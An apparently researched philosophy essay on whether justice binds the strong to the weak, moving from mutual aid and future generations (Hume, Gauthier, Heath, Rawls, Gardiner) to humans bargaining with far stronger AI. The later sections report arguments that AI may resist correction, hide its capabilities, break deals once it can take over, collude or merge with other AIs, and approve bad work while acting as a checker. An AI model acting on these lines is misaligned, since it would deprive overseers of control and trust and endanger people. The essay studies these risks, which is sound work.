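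A rule that protects members who cannot contribute can be stable when there are few such members. It is mutually advantageous in Stark's relaxed sense, but the contributors don't gain from the part that helps those who cannot contribute.

### Justice or humanity?

Sugden argued in 2021 that this part of the scheme is not mutually advantageous, even though the generous rule can be stable. He imagines mutual aid starting with agreements between pairs of self-interested people, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest. Someone who can give aid would never make such an agreement with someone who cannot.

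Sugden thinks people might include the vulnerable anyway once they had a scheme for themselves. The step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can" is small, and it would be inhumane to deny important help to people who cannot meet the entry requirements through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule is in place, each person has a selfish reason to follow it, and people come to regard breaking it as wrong. Following Hume, Sugden calls this a duty of humanity, not justice.

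On Sugden's reading of Hume's *Treatise*, duties of humanity are as strict as duties of justice, though they arise from different feelings. He takes a father's duty to care for his children to be as binding as a duty to repay a debt. A government can also enforce duties of humanity, as it does duties of justice. In Hume's time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children, funded by local property taxes. Because such duties can be enforced, Sugden's reading partly answers Zagorac's worry that humanity is unreliable.

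Eriksson thinks it still matters whether protection is called justice or generosity. She accepts that an outsider who did nothing to help grow a group's tomatoes can ask for some as a kindness but cannot demand them. This seems much less plausible if the outsider wanted to help but could not, and has no other way to survive. Calling an arrangement unjust is also a more serious charge than calling it ungenerous, and people who have to appeal to others' kindness are in a weaker position than people with a claim.

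The difference would matter most if the contributors decided to drop the rule. Sugden explains much of the sense of obligation by people's expectations. On his account, people resent it when someone deliberately harms them by not doing what they had good reason to expect, and others sympathise with them. As long as the farmers maintain the practice of feeding their neighbour, he can resent a refusal. If they stop for long enough, he will no longer expect grain and will have to rely on whatever humanity they still feel.

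## What can people who do not yet exist claim?

The farmers' neighbour can resent being refused grain, and he may one day regain the means to harm them. The people who will farm the same valley in three hundred years can do nothing to the two farmers, even if they are richer, better armed and more numerous, because the farmers will be dead by then. But the farmers can improve or ruin the soil those people will farm.

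Power can shift among people who are alive at the same time, so the strong have some reason to worry about how the weak may treat them later. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that the imbalance of power between living people and those in the remote future is permanent. Living people also affect who will exist. For example, the European Commission found that its student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, most of which would probably not have happened otherwise.

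Some philosophers argue that people who do not exist cannot have rights. The encyclopedia convincingly answers that future people will have rights when they are alive, and that what people do now can violate those rights, much as a mine buried today can injure a child born next year. Contractarians have a different problem, since nobody alive now seems to gain anything by respecting those rights.

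### Barry and time's arrow

In a 1978 essay, *Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations*, Brian Barry asked whether Hume's conditions for justice could hold between generations. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt, 2015) quotes his answer that "things look black for future generations". Barry was confident that people would remain moderately selfish. He was less sure that scarcity would remain moderate, since all of humanity might one day be destitute. He thought rough equality of power was impossible because, given "time's arrow", people can affect their successors but not their predecessors.

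Barry concluded that Hume's conditions were mistaken. Doctors who cannot save everyone should still choose fairly among their patients, so justice still applies under extreme scarcity. Even perfectly benevolent people might divide things unfairly. Barry objected most strongly to the condition of equality. His example was Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who asked the United States for justice. A follower of Hume would have to tell Red Cloud that justice had no place in dealings between Native Americans and whites, given "the superiority of the rifle to the bow and arrow".

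Most people will agree with Barry about Red Cloud, and if they do, they can't dismiss later generations merely for being powerless. But Gauthier distrusts moral intuitions of this kind, and he tries to show that later generations have more power than they seem to.

### Each generation needs the next

Gauthier replies that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with both older and younger people. When people settle terms with their elders, they must consider that they will need similar terms from those who come after them, who will in turn need them from their own successors.

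Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates the idea with a man who wants his daughter to look after him in old age. She will want the same from his nephew, who is not yet born, and everyone knows that the nephew will help her only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If the man spends the £10,000 he could have left the nephew, his daughter will save for her own old age instead of caring for him. As long as paid care would cost him more than £10,000, he is better off leaving the money for the nephew, even if he will die before the nephew is born.

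Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, denied that Gauthier's arguments give people reason to conserve resources. He objected that if each generation will save for the next only when earlier generations have saved, none will ever start. Joseph Heath answered with a model of indirect reciprocity between overlapping generations.

Suppose everyone works for one stage of life and is too old to work in the next. Each worker gives his elders a sack of grain, which is worth 1 to him but 1.5 to someone who can't grow any. Over his life he gives up 1 and receives 1.5, so he gains 0.5. Workers support their elders unless those elders wrongly refused to support their own. Someone who refuses keeps 1 now but loses 1.5 later, so he does better to give as long as he values a later gain at more than two thirds of an equal gain now.

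The punishment is credible because the successors who carry it out keep their grain and are still entitled to support later. The scheme can also get started, because the first workers have reason to give grain to the first elders, who never gave any themselves, if they expect their own successors to do the same for them.

*Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (Heath 2025) finds this kind of cooperation in modern retirement. Most people could not store enough food for their old age, so they give up part of what they produce while working and rely on younger people to provide for them later. Their savings are only claims on what others will produce, and younger people could refuse to honour those claims, for example by letting inflation destroy their value. Heath estimates that people in rich countries give up about 20 per cent of their earnings and can then expect about 18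 years of retirement.

In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, Bognár (2024) uses a simple model to show how such cooperation can break down, and relates it to population trends. In the grain example, if each generation is only two thirds the size of the one before, each old person receives two thirds of a sack. That is worth 1, the same as what he gave up, so he no longer gains from the scheme.

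These payments go to the old, and a society could keep making them for centuries while each generation used up more of the soil. Heath therefore needed a further argument to protect later generations.

### Using up the soil

Arrhenius gives a simplified version of that argument. People live for eighty years, in four stages of twenty, and at any time four generations share a cornfield. If x of the four cooperate, each of them gets 2x and anyone who defects gets 2x + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3. People in their last stage always defect, since nobody can punish them later, which leaves three cooperators. A person who cooperates in his first three stages gets 6 in each and 9 in the last, or 27 in all. If he defects in his first stage, only two cooperators remain, so he gets 7. Everyone then stops cooperating, and he gets 3 in each later stage, or 16 in all.

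Now suppose the people alive today can use a fertiliser that raises their own harvest by half but destroys the soil for good eighty years later. Those who farm just before the soil fails have no future cooperation to lose, so they defect. People one stage earlier expect this and defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, until cooperation collapses among the people with the fertiliser. Heath concluded that every generation can threaten all earlier ones, because they can foresee that it will refuse to cooperate if they leave it nothing. In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (Heath 1997), he stresses that people would avoid such policies out of self-interest, without any obligation to posterity.

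Heath saw signs of this in Canada, where some baby boomers wanted to leave the public pension plan. He thought they had paid in so little that they expected younger workers to refuse to make up the difference. The example supports his claim that an unfair scheme can collapse before later participants actually refuse to pay, but it involves younger people whose lives would overlap with the boomers' own.

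Arrhenius first questions reasoning backwards from a distant end, which requires people to be extremely confident in one another's rationality. He then argues that, even if the reasoning works, people can still exploit their successors in several ways:

- They can do damage that doesn't last. If the fertiliser ruins the soil for only one twenty-year stage, people who live through that stage still gain by cooperating before and after it. One of them gets 22 over his life if he keeps to the rules and at most 14 if he defects at the start. The people who farm after the soil recovers can use the fertiliser again.
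- They can leave their successors almost nothing. If cooperation will yield only slightly more than the 3 that people get without it, later people will still cooperate, because a little more is better than none.
- They can make it worse for later people not to cooperate. By emptying the rivers and forests as well, the first users could reduce what people get without cooperation to 0 and what they get with it to 1. Later people would then have to cooperate to survive.

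In the last case, earlier people lower their successors' fallback, as the first farmer did when he threatened to trample the second's field.

Heath recognised that his threat doesn't rule out every bad arrangement. He proposed that people choose among the stable ones by imagining a bargain between the generations, which would share the gains roughly equally. Later generations would refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke its terms. Arrhenius replies that they would harm themselves by refusing, so earlier generations have no reason to expect it. He adds that if the imaginary bargain decides what is fair, the appeal to self-interest is redundant. Heath could answer that Gauthier's agents are disposed to reject unfair terms even when they would gain a little by accepting. That disposition might deter elders who will still be alive when their successors refuse, but not those who will have died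 by then.

### A harm that arrives in three centuries

Suppose people can save 1 unit by dumping dangerous waste instead of storing it safely. The containers will leak in three hundred years, and the people alive then will lose 100 units. If a generation lasts twenty-five years, those people belong to the thirteenth generation, counting the one that dumped the waste as the first.

The second generation loses nothing when the first dumps its waste, so it has no selfish reason to object, and it also wants to save 1 by dumping its own. The same is true of each later pair of neighbouring generations, so the second and third would agree to dump if they negotiated. The pension scheme survives the leak, because people still gain by giving up a sack worth 1 and later receiving one worth 1.5, so Heath's threat that cooperation will unravel never arises.

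People could in theory protect the thirteenth generation with a rule that workers give nothing to elders who dumped waste or supported others who did. Anyone who dumped would then save 1 and lose 1.5. Such a rule could be stable, like the rule of throwing grain into the river each year. But the first twelve generations would have to adopt and maintain it, and they would all be better off without it.

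Gauthier's proviso doesn't forbid the dumping either. Like the man upstream who polluted the river in Gauthier's example, the first generation gains nothing from the presence of the people it harms. It would save the same 1 if the human race were about to die out. The dumping may not even make anyone worse off by Gauthier's measure, because over three centuries the choice will probably affect who meets whom, and the people who suffer from the leak might never have been born otherwise. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Heath avoids it because he appeals only to the interests of the living, which is also why he can't explain what is wrong with the dumping.

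Climate change has much the same structure. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner 2006) calls its effects "seriously backloaded", because today's warming comes mainly from past emissions and the full effects of today's emissions will come later. It cites an estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. People who burn the fuel get cheap energy, while most of the harm falls on others, and each new generation faces the same temptation once it has the power to decide. Gardiner's *Protecting future generations* calls this "intergenerational buck-passing" and finds it in nuclear protection too. Unlike in the waste example, some of the harm from climate change arrives within a lifetime. Living people therefore have a selfish reason to cut emissions, but a much weaker one than the total harm would justify.

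Gardiner argues in *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009) that generations face a worse problem than the prisoner's dilemma, and that the links Gauthier and Rawls propose between generations do not solve it. Everyone in a prisoner's dilemma would gain from an enforced agreement, whereas in the waste example the first twelve generations would lose from an agreement to stop dumping. Once they have dumped their waste, the thirteenth will lose 100 whatever it does, so it would also be worse off if it gave up dumping. If every generation dumps, each from the thirteenth onwards loses 100 and saves 1, yet none of them has a selfish reason to stop.

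### Rawls's two accounts of saving

Rawls had trouble explaining what is owed to later generations, even though he rejected bargaining power as a basis for justice. In the original position, the parties know that they all belong to the same generation but not which one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and the parties can't change that, so if they care only about themselves, they will choose to save nothing. The difference principle doesn't help. The earliest generation is likely to be the poorest, and nobody can send anything back to it, so under the principle it should keep everything it has.

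In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls first solved this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Barry objected that "the limits of caring are the limits of justice". If each generation cares half as much about the next generation's concerns as about its own, the concern halves twelve times by the thirteenth generation. A loss of 100 to that generation then counts for about 0.02, far less than the 1 saved by dumping the waste. Parents would store the waste safely only if they gave their children's concerns at least about 68 per cent of the weight of their own.

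Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations* (1976), defended a similar view and accepted that people's duties of justice concerning future generations are not owed to those generations. In his version, the parties know that people commonly care about their offspring, so they protect themselves against turning out to be parents whose children face a ruined world. The duty is therefore indirect, like Jane's duty concerning Bob's dog, which she owes to Bob.

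In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls dropped the assumption that the parties care about their descendants. The parties take no interest in one another, but they may agree only to a principle that they "must want all previous generations to have followed". A party who doesn't know when she will live would want earlier people to have stored their waste safely, so she must accept the same rule for her own generation. Each generation should save something for the next until just institutions are secure. After that, people need only preserve those institutions, though Rawls also thinks they should leave at least as much as they received.

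Rawls's first account stays closer to mutual advantage. It drops Gauthier's assumption that people don't care about one another, but later people still get only what the living want for them. A contractarian who let people's attachments influence their bargaining, as Eggers suggested, could say much the same without a veil of ignorance. The second account keeps the selfish parties but gives up mutual advantage between generations, since the first twelve would each be better off by 1 without the rule. Barry recommended this solution in his 1978 essay, before Rawls adopted it, and argued that it would require Rawls to abandon the circumstances of justice.

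Brandstedt agrees that it does, but regrets it because he thinks the new rule has too little to do with what motivates people. He would rather treat justice as a solution to practical problems, which change over time and now include climate change. This is a sensible way to think about policy, but a leak in three hundred years is a practical problem only for people who already care about those it would harm.

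The second account does protect the thirteenth generation, however little anyone cares about it. Rawls means the principle to bind every generation, including the thirteenth, so people who have just paid 100 for their ancestors' waste must still spend 1 to store their own.

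## What happens to humans who bargain with far stronger AI?

Animals, infants and future people are all weaker than the human adults alive today. But as Brian Barry pointed out, all humans would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures if they met a species with far more advanced technology. Some philosophers and computer scientists think people may soon build artificial intelligence (AI) that puts humans in that position.

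### Domination in either direction

In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) considers AI with a humanlike moral psychology. It would understand fairness much as people do and feel the same temptations to ignore it. Arvan thinks such AI would plausibly be conscious and deserve much the same rights as people. His "New Control Problem" is how to stop humans and AI from dominating each other, whereas most discussions of control are about how humans can keep AI under their control.

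Arvan doubts that humans and a far stronger AI would be in the circumstances of justice, which for Rawls include the condition that nobody can dominate the rest. The AI might reason far better than people, manipulate their behaviour and move anywhere through computer networks. It might then take over governments or exterminate people who were in its way. If people protected themselves with off switches and built-in limits, they could harm the AI without fear of retaliation, and Arvan expects they would abuse that power too. They might even design the AI so that it could not object.

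Arvan finds problems with every remedy he considers. If the AI is a person, it may be unjust to cap its intelligence or keep it under constant surveillance. Enhancing human abilities to match the AI's could start an arms race.

Arvan thinks it would be a moral horror to enslave AI persons, however helpless they were, so he doesn't share Hume's conclusion that the strong owe the weak no justice. He treats the circumstances of justice as conditions without which justice is unlikely to be achieved, which avoids Estlund's objection to treating them as limits on what is just. His prediction is plausible for AI that shares human selfishness, but less informative about AI with quite different motives.

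### Deals that last until the balance shifts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* without assuming that AI would resemble people. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. They expect AI agents to try to preserve themselves, because an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps existing. Humans could strike a deal with such an agent while it was useful but too weak to overpower them. Bengio and colleagues think the deal would probably last only until the agent could take over.

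Peace between humans and AI can be compared to peace between two countries with nuclear weapons. It is stable as long as each side knows that it would not survive attacking the other, but not if one finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Predators and prey can also coexist, since a predator that ate all its prey would starve. But companies are designing AI to do the work that people do, so AI may be more like an invasive species that competes with a native one for the same niche. The native species often declines and sometimes dies out.

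Hobbes reasoned similarly about a man too strong for all the others together to resist. The biological comparisons add less, because an invasive species can't make promises, and an AI might not want what humans want. Still, if the AI does want the same resources and keeps to the deal only because it fears humans, it has no reason to continue once it stops fearing them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents unless they can first make them safe by design.

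### Peace on worse terms than before

Even a deal that lasts can be bad for the weaker side. Weak had 4 units before he met Strong, but he accepted 3.5 because he would otherwise have had 1. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that humans could end up in the same position. He borrows "mutualism" from biology for a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other. For humans, this means doing better than they did before AI, their no-interaction baseline. But bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which may be much lower if the AI can fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials.

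In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, so that s is 10. They now need only a tenth of the resources to reach the same 0.63, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

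The AI uses the rest for its own goal, and its output is its capability multiplied by its share. But it may need human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get too little to keep these going, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. When θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without human help, and when θ is 1, it can produce just as much without that help.

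The AI may also care about humans. Its payoff is

(1 − α) × its goal output + α × human welfare,

where α is its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare. Mohseni makes no claim about whether AI has feelings, and needs to assume only that it acts as if it had goals.

### When exchange is enough

Suppose the AI gives human welfare no weight. Without humans, it would have all the resources but produce only a fraction θ of its full output. If it leaves humans a share x of the resources and they cooperate, it produces a fraction 1 − x, so it gains from cooperation only if x is less than 1 − θ. Humans need more than a tenth of the resources to do better than before AI, so exchange alone can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.9. This assumes that a tenth is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going. The AI's capability doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies the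 AI's output by the same factor with or without humans.

Below 0.9, a good bargain is possible, but humans may not get one. Suppose they need only a twentieth of the resources to keep working, and would lose half their pre-AI welfare of 0.63 if talks failed, so their disagreement point is about 0.32. An AI patient enough to hold out for its best terms would offer them the twentieth, which gives them a welfare of about 0.39. They would have reason to accept, although they would be worse off than before AI. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

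Competition can help or hurt humans. If several AIs want to work with them, the AIs may bid the human share up to 1 − θ. But if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups of people, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controlled the supply of computer chips could therefore do well while most people did badly.

Humans also have leverage if they can damage what the AI produces, like the farmers' neighbour with his box of matches. Suppose the AI is fully independent but humans could destroy 2 units of its output. At a capability of 10, leaving them a tenth of the resources loses it 1 unit, so it would rather do that than fight. At a capability of 100, leaving them a tenth loses it 10 units, so it would rather take the damage. To keep that share, humans must therefore be able to do more damage as the AI becomes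 more capable. Even then, Mohseni would not call the relationship mutualistic, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and humans can't hurt it, it loses output on everything it leaves them. It will then leave them a tenth of the resources only if it cares about them enough. If its capability is κ, this costs it κ/10 in output and gives humans a welfare of 0.63. The AI is no worse off than it would be without humans only if

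0.63α ≥ (1 − α)κ/10.

At a capability of 10, α must be at least 1/1.63, or about 0.61, and at a capability of 100, at least 10/10.63, or about 0.94. These minimums apply to any way of bargaining. An AI that could dictate the terms would choose the division it liked best, so it would have to care somewhat more about humans before it left them a tenth.

| AI capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI dictates terms |
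|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The minimum weight depends on the units chosen for human welfare and AI output, so 0.94 can't be used as a target for a real system. If every human welfare figure were ten times as large, the minimum would be 0.14 at a capability of 10 and 0.61 at a capability of 100. But in any fixed units, this weight approaches 1 in this example as capability grows.

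That result depends above all on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni defines this to mean that the value of one more unit of resources to the AI must grow without limit relative to its value to humans who are just at their old level of welfare. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might fit this definition, but one that only had to keep a building warm would not. He supports the assumption by noting that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This makes it plausible that such an AI would want more resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would value each further unit more as it grew more capable.

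The alignment weight required in Mohseni's model depends heavily on whether the value of the AI's output is assumed to grow with its capability. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's other quantities. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment weight of at least 0.9 when the output's value grew with capability, and none did when it did not. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

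Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that more capable AI will be more independent, better at bargaining, more dangerous to fight and harder to hurt. These assumptions seem reasonable for AI that can run its own factories and power stations, but people might keep control of something it needs.

Alignment must also last as developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. A version that leaves humans a tenth of the resources keeps less for itself than a version that leaves them nothing. If versions that keep more spread faster, the selfish version will spread unless its expected penalty exceeds a tenth of its resources. Monitors who caught it 30 per cent of the time and took half its resources would be enough, since the expected loss would be 15 per cent. If they caught it only 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss would be 5 per cent and the selfish version would spread.

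### Would humans still have something to sell?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates with a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, although Betty is slower, because Alice could earn $500 from legal work in the half hour she saves.

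An AI might hire people for the same reason, if it had too few computer chips to do everything. People don't need chips to live, so the AI could leave them the simpler jobs and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people do need, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve. Smith recognises this exception, as do Salib and Goldstein.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what the AI produces. To do as well as before, they must add more than the share of resources they need. If their work raises the AI's output from 95 per cent of its full level to 100 per cent, the AI will give up at most 5 per cent of the resources in return, but humans in the example need 10 per cent. Similarly, Alice would not hire Betty if Betty needed $600 to get by.

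### Would an independent AI leave humans alone?

Matthew Barnett points out in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which Mohseni discusses, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. A master who depends on his slaves' work has a reason to stop them from leaving, but one who has no use for them might let them go. If the AI's goal is limited and people mainly want to consume, the AI can easily achieve its goal without taking what people have.

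Mohseni accepts much of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, the humans' disagreement point is the same as their no-interaction baseline. They may gain nothing from the AI, but they are no worse off than before. He thinks this changes if the AI's goals are insatiable, because it will want human land and energy too. The AI could do harm without being hostile, just as people, as Bengio and colleagues observe, are causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to.

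People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as have enough to live on. Correction could stop the AI from achieving even a limited goal, so the AI has a reason to resist unless it cares enough about what people want. The better human oversight works, the more the AI loses by accepting it. Barnett's point therefore gives more reason to expect people to survive than to stay in charge.

A related objection is that supporting people would take only a tiny share of the resources in a rich economy. Suppose resources become a hundred times as productive for humans by the time the AI's capability reaches 100. Humans then need only a hundredth of the resources, and the minimum alignment weight falls from 0.94 back to 0.61. If this productivity grows as fast as AI capability, the weight never has to approach 1.

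This is a good objection to the claim that alignment would have to be nearly perfect. But it doesn't show why an AI with no concern for humans would leave them even the hundredth. Mohseni points to the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The country had become much richer and could have afforded to keep them, but few people had a reason to. He adds that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need, but only up to a point.

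### Settling terms in advance

If humans are going to lose their leverage, they might try to settle terms while they still have it. But an AI whose power is growing can't easily make a promise that will bind it later. In Mohseni's model, humans can stop the development of more capable AI, and they do so if they expect it to leave them with worse terms. They stop even when both sides would have gained from continuing on other terms, because the AI could not credibly promise to keep those terms.

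A moderately aligned AI can make this problem worse. In one of his examples, humans stopped development, which left both sides worse off, in 65 per cent of the situations he tested when the AI gave human welfare no weight, and in 86 per cent when it gave human welfare a weight of 0.8. The more aligned AI gave humans such good terms at first that they had more to lose by continuing. The problem disappeared only when the weight passed about 0.995.

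Humans would also have to know when to halt AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI would have a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni therefore recommends that humans work out early how to bind AI to future terms, and that they base the decision to halt on more than capability.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their goal is to protect humans by making peaceful trade more valuable to both sides than conflict.

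Today an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or reprogram it. An AI with its own goals would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to act before it could. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

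One argument is that a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent conflict between humans and AI, because whatever AI gains from the right, humans lose. In a model of this bargain, humans must leave AI more than 1,000 for it to do better by obeying than by fighting. They must also keep more than 3,000 to do better than they would by leaving AI alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999, because the two shares must total more than 4,000.

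Humans and AIs can both gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 trades each side will have gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Courts could enforce these small contracts one at a time, but not a general promise not to attack, because if either side broke that promise and won, there might be no court left to hear the case.

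The calculation doesn't discount later gains, which may be worth less to the AI than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades would be needed. But if a gain in the next round is worth d times as much as one now, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − d), which is more than the 5,000 from attacking only if d is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted gains by 5 per cent a year would need about 86 such trades with humans every year, which would bring in about 5 per cent of what it could get by attacking.

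The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however long it has already traded. A real AI could trade for years, keep what it had earned and then attack, so it would compare the gains from an attack with the gains from future trade. If it needs humans less each year, the gains from trade shrink, and Mohseni expects them to reach zero when it becomes fully independent.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Giving AIs legal rights could help by showing that humans mean to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became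 more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about trade between humans, none of whom could do without other people.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it had nothing to gain or fear from people. "We are dead either way," they write. They think an AI could be far more capable than humans without reaching that point, partly because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer to keep the peace and divide the 20 per cent that war would have destroyed.

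However, even if war would be so destructive that both sides prefer a peaceful deal, the deal may leave the weaker side with very little. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect to get about 98 per cent by fighting. Humans could then get at most about 2 per cent in a peaceful deal. If they needed 10 per cent to live as well as before, they would be much worse off despite the peace.

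Rights could also help an AI become strong enough not to need them, since it could use its earnings to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would let it keep its rights only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous. They reasonably point out that an AI with no property has little to lose from punishment. But the threat of losing property works only if somebody can take it away. Mohseni argues that once humans can't, they must rely on another AI to enforce the law, or on a constraint inside the AI itself. In either case, human safety again depends on alignment.

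The proposal is most promising for AI that can threaten humans but still needs them. Even then, it gives humans reason to expect peace but doesn't guarantee them good terms.

### Teaching AI to look for agreement

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should base its decisions on what the people affected would agree to. Working this out in full would often take too long, so the AI would use shortcuts. It might follow a familiar rule in ordinary cases and imagine a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. For example, a town may forbid noise after 10 p.m., but if all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, the AI should recognise that the rule doesn't serve its purpose that night.

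To illustrate the idea, the researchers gave language models 240 cases that an AI assistant might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody could reach him to ask. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but much worse on those where everyone would gain by breaking a rule. Models told to imagine a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote much longer answers. Models told to choose a method first did well with less effort. The researchers decided the right answers themselves, and they only instructed the models rather than training them. They leave training models to reason this way for future work, perhaps by having several AIs argue on behalf of different people.

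Although Levine and colleagues call their view contractualism, its main formula is closer to contractarianism. They say self-interested agents join a contract because each expects to do better than under his best alternative. Like Nash, they multiply the gains, but they include everyone the decision affects. Their formula is therefore much more favourable to the weak than Gauthier's. If the two farmers' neighbour counts as affected, an AI using it to divide the surplus would give him one and a third sacks, as if the farmers needed his consent to any deal.

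The result also depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. Levine and colleagues measure them from what people would have without cooperation, which could mean either the no-interaction baseline or the disagreement point. For Strong and Weak, the first gives Weak 6 units and the second only 3.5. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements reached by coercion, which suggests that Strong should not profit from predation. But the formula doesn't ensure this by itself, so it would need an added constraint, something like Gauthier's Lockean proviso. Otherwise, the stronger an AI became, the less it would have to offer humans for an agreement to count as mutually beneficial.

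An AI that reasoned from a fair starting point and acted on the result could protect humans even after they had lost all their leverage. It would then be following the agreement because of its training rather than for anything it could gain from them. The experiment measured whether models could find the right answer, but not whether they would act on it when they could get more by ignoring it.

Training may also teach an AI to value something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as the approval of the people who grade its answers. An AI with a weight of 0.95 would exceed the minimum of 0.94 in the earlier example. But Mohseni calculates that if half of that weight went to something unrelated to human welfare, the AI's effective weight would be only about 0.90, and humans would be worse off than they were before AI.

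## Could AI systems form coalitions that exclude humans?

If a single powerful AI could leave humans with almost nothing, having many AIs with different goals might be safer, provided they don't collude against humans. Humans could then side with some of them against the others. Hobbes thought the weakest man could kill the strongest by joining with others, and Hume thought women could break the "confederacy" of men by winning over individual members. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, similarly hopes that a variety of AIs would check one another like the branches of the US government. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the institute's book *Gaming the Future*, argues that the government's checks work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs may be much better at it.

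### Agreements that humans cannot join

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he argues that humans could not take part in agreements between superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

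Point 35 applies this to plans for setting AIs against each other, such as having one AI check another's work. Even if the checker doesn't care about the other AI's goal, it may do better by approving bad work than by reporting it if it can verify the other AI's promise to share the gains. Yudkowsky concludes that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one.

In Gauthier's theory, constrained maximizers do better than cheats only if they recognise one another often enough and cheats rarely exploit them. AIs that could read each other's code perfectly would always recognise a cheat, so they would benefit from keeping agreements even if few other AIs did. Humans can't read the code, and an AI may be unable to verify what a human intends. AIs could therefore meet Gauthier's conditions for morality better than people do and still have no reason to include people.

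Some writers on AI safety argue that AIs could go further and merge. Two AIs would jointly build a successor whose goal was a compromise between theirs, and hand over their resources to it. If one AI wants to maximise U1 and the other U2, the successor could maximise

wU1 + (1 − w)U2,

where the weight w reflects their bargaining power.

Human agreements often fail because one side later has reason to break them. Merging would solve this problem for AI systems. Suppose one AI would win a war against another nine times out of ten, but the war would destroy much of what they were fighting over. Both would do better to draw lots, with the stronger AI given a 90 per cent chance of winning. But if the stronger AI lost the draw, it would have reason to fight anyway. If the two merged into a successor that controlled everything, neither would be left to break the deal.

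People could not easily join such a merger, because they don't know how to write down their values precisely enough to build them into a successor, or how to check that someone else has done so. If they did know, they could have built an AI that shared their values in the first place. Merging would also make it harder to build safe AI that can compete. An AI that lets people correct it or switch it off might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so developers might have to choose between the safeguard and the advantages of merging.

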